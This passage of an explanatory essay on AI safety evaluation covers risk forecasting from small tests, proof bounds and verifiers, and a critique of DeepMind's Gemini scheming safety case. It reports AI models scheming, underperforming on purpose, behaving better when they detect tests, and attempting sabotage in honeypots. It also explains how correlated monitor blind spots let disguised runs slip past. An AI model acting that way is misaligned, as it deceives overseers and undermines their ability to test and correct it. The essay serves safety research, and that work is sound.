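The Alignment Research Center now aims to beat sampling for any trained network. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes the underlying conjecture, that if sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) demonstrates this for wide, simple networks with random weights, using an algorithm that never runs them. Those networks are untrained, so the harder part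 of the conjecture is still open.

### Forecasting use from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk from many queries by testing a few. They measure the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, even if the behaviour never appears in the test. They then extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries, using a result from the statistics of extremes. If that result applies, the logarithm of the highest risk shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

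Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, from −13.8 to −9.2. Continuing the pattern gives:

| Riskiest query in | Chance of a harmful answer | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 | forecast |
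| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |

Small errors in the measurements change the forecasts a lot. If the second measurement had been 1 in 100,000, the last forecast would have been about 1 in 3,000.

The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes, 72 percent were that close. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries.

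Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easier to compute than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key word, the method correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether the highest risk would exceed one half.

Angell and colleagues later used their more efficient risk estimates for similar forecasts. They took 309 requests, each worded 25 ways, and split the resulting 7,725 queries into 30 percent for testing and 70 percent for simulated use. Estimates from the test queries reliably predicted the highest risk among the rest. But both groups came from the same collection, so the experiment doesn't show whether the forecasts would remain reliable if users began asking for different things.

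### A true bound or a good guess

An estimate that could be wrong in either direction can still be more informative than a true bound. Suppose a developer must choose between two models and can prove only that each fails at most 100 percent of the time. If the estimated failure rates are 1 in 1,000 for the first model and 1 in 10 million for the second, the developer has good reason to prefer the second, even if each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten.

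Jones and colleagues tested this kind of comparison by forecasting which of two models would write the more effective attack within a fixed budget. The forecasts were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always picking the more frequent winner. When the true risks differed more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time.

A developer can also add a safety margin based on past errors. In the tests with 900 queries, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, so multiplying every forecast by ten would have left at most 14 percent of them too low. This gives an upper limit with a known failure rate, but only for cases like those in the tests.

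An attacker who searches for the worst input breaks that condition. The estimate doesn't change, so the model's developer might have no warning until the attack succeeds. Ordinary changes in use can have the same effect. Jones and colleagues didn't test these changes or attackers who adapt.

Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the risk over an input distribution broad enough to give every possible input at least a tiny probability. Any failure would then count toward the risk, however unusual the input. But the probabilities could become extremely small, and the definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that a model couldn't meet it by accident.

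A silent error becomes more likely if developers train a model to lower its estimated risk, which the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes as a long-term aim. Training might make the model safer, or it might produce weights for which the estimate is too low. A valid upper bound rules out the second outcome for the inputs it covers.

A change in use can invalidate a generalisation bound too, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. But a bound is guaranteed to hold if its stated assumptions do, while an estimate can be badly wrong even when the inputs are exactly as expected. For accidents in ordinary use, a tested estimate with a margin is usually more helpful than a vacuous bound. Against a capable attacker, neither is a reason to believe the model is safe.

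## Combining methods that err in opposite directions

An outer bound and an inner bound on the same quantity are more useful together than alone, because the true value must lie between them and the gap measures what is still unknown. In the results on image classifiers, certified and attacked accuracy were two such bounds, and the gap between them was 0.85 points for one network and about 42 points for another.

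### Closing the gap

For f(x) = x − x², one interval calculation showed that the output never exceeds 1, and the sample at x = 0.2 showed that it can reach 0.16. Cutting the inputs into pieces lowers the upper figure. On a piece from a to b, x is at most b and x² is at least a², so f is at most b − a². If there are n equal pieces and n is even, the highest of these limits comes from the piece that starts at 0.5:

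(0.5 + 1/n) − 0.5² = 0.25 + 1/n.

A sample at 0.5 raises the lower bound to 0.25, so the gap between the bounds is 1/n with n pieces. Twenty pieces are enough to prove that f never exceeds 0.3, which the single interval could not prove. The sample rules out any upper limit below 0.25.

No finite number of pieces is enough to show whether f ever exceeds 0.25. It never does, so no sample can be a counterexample, but the upper bound of 0.25 + 1/n is always slightly too high to prove it. The proof needs a different idea, such as rewriting f as 0.25 − (x − 0.5)². A square is never negative, so f can't exceed 0.25.

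Proving a limit of 0.251 takes 1,000 equal pieces. If we halve only the pieces whose limits are still too high, 124 are enough, because pieces far from 0.5 can stay large.

### Refining the model after a false alarm

*Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, a 2000 report by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, automates this kind of selective effort for hardware and software. The method starts with a coarse model that allows everything the real system can do and more. It then repeats three steps:

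1. Try to prove the model safe. If the proof succeeds, the real system is safe too.
2. Otherwise, take the counterexample that the model produced and check whether the real system can follow it. If it can, the counterexample is a witness and the system is unsafe.
3. If it can't, work out which missing detail allowed the false alarm, add that detail to the model, and start again.

The program from the first section, which divides by the absolute value of an odd number between −3 and 3, shows how this works. Interval analysis warns of a division by zero, but only the input 0 could cause one, and 0 is not odd, so the warning is false. Splitting the inputs at 0 and keeping only the odd numbers gives the intervals [−3, −1] and [1, 3]. The divisor then lies in [1, 3], so the proof succeeds without the analysis having to represent oddness in general.

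Clarke and colleagues tried their method on a Fujitsu hardware design with about 500 latches (one-bit memory cells) and found it competitive. For a system with finitely many states, the loop eventually stops, because each refinement separates states that the model had merged. For other systems it may run forever, as splitting would with the limit of 0.25.

Refining an abstraction until it never raises a false alarm is usually infeasible. *A Correctness and Incorrectness Program Logic* (Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that for any nontrivial abstraction, some program will make every sound analysis using it raise a false alarm. Even for a program as simple as ReLU, making intervals exact for the test "is x negative?" would require an analysis nearly as detailed as listing every possible state.

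One proposal is to avoid false alarms only for the inputs that matter in a particular proof. It uses a logic that derives an inner bound whose smallest enclosing interval is also the smallest interval around the exact set of results. For f, the outputs 0 and 0.25 are enough, since the interval around them is [0, 0.25], the true range. Any limit that holds for 0 and 0.25 therefore holds for every output, and a limit that either one breaks is false because both are actual outputs. The difficulty is showing that no output lies outside the interval, which the logic does by checking at each step of the program that the abstraction loses nothing important on the relevant inputs.

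### May and must

In a large program, analysing each procedure again at every call would take too long. *Compositional May-Must Program Analysis* (Godefroid, Nori and Rajamani, 2009) describes an algorithm called SMASH that instead stores two kinds of summary for each procedure. A "may" summary is an outer bound, which holds for every run, and a "must" summary is an inner bound, which describes something that at least one run does.

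Each kind of summary can help to produce the other. Suppose a procedure divides by a number that a second procedure returns. If a may summary shows that the second procedure never returns zero, a bug finder can stop looking for a division by zero at that point. If a must summary shows that it can return zero, the prover can stop trying to rule that out, and the bug finder can use the summary as one step towards a witness. Nori and colleagues report that SMASH significantly outperformed methods that used only one kind of summary in tests on 69 Windows Vista device drivers.

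### Branch and bound

The leading neural network verifiers combine attacks with linear bounds. They usually attack first, because a successful attack settles the question quickly. If the attack fails, the verifier computes a lower bound on the margin. If that bound isn't positive, the verifier splits the problem in two, often by treating a ReLU neuron as on in one half and off in the other. The neuron is exactly linear in each half, so the bounds become tighter.

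*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a network's output plus 2.5 must never be negative. The verifier's first lower bound on this sum is −2.1, but the counterexample it produces is false. Splitting the problem in two gives bounds of −1.8 and −2, again with false counterexamples. After splitting each half again, the verifier proves two of the four subproblems safe, finds another false counterexample in the third, and finds a real one in the fourth, which shows that the network is unsafe.

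That quarter came from the half with the lower bound of −2. A verifier that always splits the piece most likely to contain a counterexample would have found it after examining five problems instead of seven. Zhang and colleagues built a tool called Oliva on this idea and tested it on 690 problems. It was up to 25 times as fast as existing methods on handwritten digits and up to 80 times as fast on CIFAR-10. Oliva helped most when the network was unsafe. If the network is safe, the verifier has to prove every piece safe, in whatever order it takes them.

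### Samples that tighten a proof

An inner bound can also improve an outer bound when no counterexample exists. The tool DualApp does this for networks that use S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), instead of ReLU. Verifiers enclose the curve between two straight lines, and the best lines depend on which inputs the neuron can receive. Computing that range exactly is as hard as the original problem, so verifiers use an outer bound on it.

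Suppose the outer bound on a neuron's input is [−2, 2], but the sampled inputs all lie in [−1, 1]. A line that touches the sigmoid at 2 is about 0.17 too high at x = 0, while one that touches it at 1 is only 0.03 too high there. DualApp therefore tries the second line first and checks that it stays above the curve on all of [−2, 2], which it does. If the outer bound were [−3, 2], the line would drop below the curve near −3, and DualApp would have to use a looser one. DualApp uses the samples only to choose which line to try first, so a poor sample can make the result less precise but not unsound.

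*DualApp* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports improvements of "up to 71.22%" from tests of the DualApp tool on 84 networks. This figure is the increase in the certified radius, the largest change to an image that a tool can prove harmless, not in the number of images verified. It comes from one network and a comparison with the weakest of four rival methods. On the same network, DualApp's radius was 3 percent smaller than that of the best rival, NeWise.

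The published version, *A Tale of Two Approximations* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2023), leaves that network out of its main table. It reports an average improvement of 10.64 percent and a maximum of 66.53 percent. But most of that average comes from comparisons with the weaker competing methods. DualApp's improvement over the best competing method on each of the table's 16 networks ranged from 0.2 to 19 percent, with a median of about 2 percent. Sampling also made DualApp between 3 and 42 times slower than those methods.

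Xue and colleagues also compared the share of images that different tools could verify on 24 other networks. DualApp's improvements were larger there, particularly for large changes to the images. In one comparison on 100 images, it verified 5,600 percent more than the tool ERAN, which must mean 57 images instead of one. On another network, its advantage over α,β-CROWN rose from 13 percent to 244 percent as the permitted change grew by half. The evidence supports using samples to guide proofs, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the network, the competing tool and the difficulty of the task.

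### Two lower bounds do not make an upper bound

These algorithms work because each bound makes up for a weakness of the other. Combining two bounds of the same kind can give a better bound, but it still errs in the same direction. The overlap of two valid outer bounds is also a valid outer bound. Interval arithmetic gave [−1, 1] for x − x² and [0, 1] for x(1 − x), so the range must lie within [0, 1]. Similarly, the union of two inner bounds is still an inner bound. If one tester gets a model to solve 40 percent of a set of tasks and another gets it to solve 60 percent, the model can solve at least 60 percent, and a third tester might get it to solve more.

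Comparing the results of two independent searches gives an estimate of how many faults both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 faults in a system and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so if the searches were independent, it probably found about half of all faults. That would make about 30 in total, of which the teams have found 25 and missed 5. But both teams are likely to find the easy faults, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out faults that neither team could find.

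### Two monitors and their shared blind spots

Suppose two monitors each miss 10 percent of harmful runs, and the system raises an alarm when either one does. If their misses are independent, both miss only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. In general, if ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

0.01 + 0.09ρ.

If two monitors each miss 10 percent of the runs they should flag, and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, then 3.7 percent of those runs get past both. If the monitors always miss the same runs, adding the second leaves the figure at 10 percent.

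Misses can be correlated even if neither monitor influences the other, because some runs are harder to judge. Suppose one harmful run in eight is disguised, and each monitor misses 80 percent of the disguised runs, independently of the other, but catches all the other harmful runs. Each monitor then misses 10 percent of all harmful runs, and 8 percent get past both. If an attacker learns to disguise every run, 64 percent get past both. Two monitors that both read a model's chain of thought also share a weakness, because neither can find evidence in an empty one.

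False alarms add up as well. In the earlier example, one monitor examined a million actions, caught 99 of the 100 harmful ones and raised 9,999 false alarms. A second monitor with the same error rates could catch at most one more harmful action. If its false alarms were independent of the first monitor's, it would add about 9,900 of them. Under the same assumption, requiring both monitors to flag an action would nearly eliminate false alarms, but would let through any harmful action that either monitor missed.

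Developers can measure the joint miss rate, the share of harmful runs that both monitors miss, by testing the monitors on positive controls, which are runs known to be harmful. If at least one monitor flags every one of about 300 independent controls, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that the joint miss rate is at most 1 percent. This result applies only to harmful runs like the controls.

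### A proof and a test may concern different systems

An outer bound on a mathematical model and a test of the deployed system bracket the true value only if the model covers everything the deployed system can do. In the floating-point example, the verifier's outer bound contained only 1 but the deployed computer returned 0, so the two results couldn't bracket the true value.

Such a contradiction is useful because it exposes an error in the model. For example, if a car's brakes slow it by only 3 metres per second squared in a test drive, the assumption that they always slow it by at least 4 is false. A monitor can also check such assumptions during use and make the car slow down when one fails. Even if the tests and the proof agree, the model may still be wrong about untested conditions.

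### The case that Gemini could not scheme

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers don't want. The case concerned the company's internal use of its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is an inability argument, and it runs roughly as follows:

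1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it.
2. Gemini failed tests of stealth, so it lacks the necessary stealth.
3. Gemini failed tests of situational awareness, so it lacks the necessary awareness.
4. Therefore it could not cause severe harm by scheming.

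If the first premise is true, either the second or the third is enough for the conclusion, so the argument has a backup, as a pair of monitors does. If the second and third premises each have a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 percent only when their errors are independent.

The two premises probably aren't independent. In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, based on about four person-months of work by six reviewers. It lists several objections that apply to both sets of tests. For example, Gemini might have underperformed deliberately, or better software around the model might have brought out more ability. Either problem could make both premises false.

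The reviewers also counted the eleven tests of situational awareness as only about three distinct tests, because nine of them checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to complete a task. They considered only two of the five stealth tests meaningful support, one on covering up evidence and one on evading a classifier. They concluded that the results were moderate evidence that Gemini lacked the abilities these tests measured, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that matter in real use.

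The first premise differs because it has to rule out every other route to severe harm. Barrett and colleagues challenge it with two accidents in which one bad change caused great damage without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

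The second example falls short of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Neither accident involved scheming. The CrowdStrike outage does contradict the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, which the case uses to support its first premise. But accidents are weaker evidence about deliberate sabotage. A saboteur would still have to get the bad change approved, though one approval might be enough.

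### Three counter-cases

Barrett and colleagues developed three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case doesn't establish its conclusion. None of the counter-cases is an argument that Gemini would cause severe harm.

The first concerns the use of tests. The reviewers also note that developers of other safety-critical systems often have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take about 3 billion independent trials without a failure. They further argue that the tests can't distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that has it and chooses not to act on it.

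The second counter-case is about human oversight. The safety case assumes that people will watch AI systems at least as well as they watch employees, but it doesn't specify who reviews what, or how quickly someone could intervene. AI systems work faster than people, and many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once. The reviewers also found no evidence that the layers of oversight would fail independently. If a model helps write the code for its own monitors and tests, one act of sabotage could weaken several layers.

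The third counter-case is that tests of a product can't replace checks on the organisation that makes it. A result for one version of a model may not apply to the next, and a company under commercial pressure may reduce oversight after testing ends.

The reviewers also object that the tests covered the wrong system. Their model of an internal deployment has eleven components, including memory, tools, access controls and human reviewers, and they say the tests examined only the language model. This is somewhat overstated, since they also describe the language model as running in the tests as an agent on a Linux computer, with access to its own source code. The broader objection still holds, because memory that lasts across sessions, for example, could give a deployed model information it lacked during a short test.

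### What other kinds of evidence would add

Barrett and colleagues criticise the safety case for relying almost entirely on behavioural tests. Interpretability could help detect deliberate underperformance, because signs of a hidden ability might appear inside the network even when the model fails a test. Finding such signs would be strong evidence against the safety case, but not finding them would be much weaker evidence for it, because researchers see only the parts of the network they have identified. A clean test and a clean search of the network's internals are both inner bounds, so even together they don't establish a limit on what the model can do.

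Monitoring gives another chance to catch a model that should have failed its tests. If the model is scheming, though, the tests and the monitor are likely to make correlated errors. A model stealthy enough to hide its abilities from testers may also be stealthy enough to evade the monitor, so the monitor could be least reliable when the tests have missed those abilities.

Restricting access is more promising, because it can provide an outer bound that doesn't depend on the model's abilities. An agent that can only read a database can't delete it, however capable or deceptive it is, as long as the access controls work and nobody else deletes it on the agent's advice. Testers can then attack the controls to look for a case where they fail. This covers far fewer harms than DeepMind's conclusion did, but the proof and the tests would at least both be about the access controls.

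### DeepMind's response and later tests

DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the review includes no reply from DeepMind to the criticisms. DeepMind had already acknowledged many of the weaknesses in its original paper, including deliberate underperformance, noisy human baselines and tests that might not resemble real sabotage. The reviewers object that DeepMind did not then measure the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable.

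How serious this is depends on what the safety case was for. Barrett and colleagues judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, but they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or had meant it as research. In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* still described the company's approach to misalignment risk as "exploratory". The case made its assumptions clear enough for outsiders to challenge, which is a strength in a research paper, but it would have been inadequate as the main justification for giving a model wide internal access.

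DeepMind's later paper *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and Ho, 2026) addresses one of the objections, although it isn't presented as a reply. It tested Gemini models on coding tasks with opportunities to misbehave in Google's own alignment research codebases. The models did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when the prompts encouraged them to act more independently or gave them a hidden goal. These tests are much closer to real use, but they can't repair the inability argument because they measure whether a model tends to scheme, not whether it could do so successfully.

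Simulated tests gave less reassuring results. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports misbehaviour in about 2 to 3 percent of scenarios, and in up to 8 percent when an automated auditor tried to provoke it. Gemini usually behaved more safely when it recognised that it was being tested. A model that recognises tests could therefore look safe in several of them for the same reason, and more tests of that kind would not reveal the problem. Krakovna and colleagues found low rates of such recognition in the real codebases, so those results are less vulnerable to this error.
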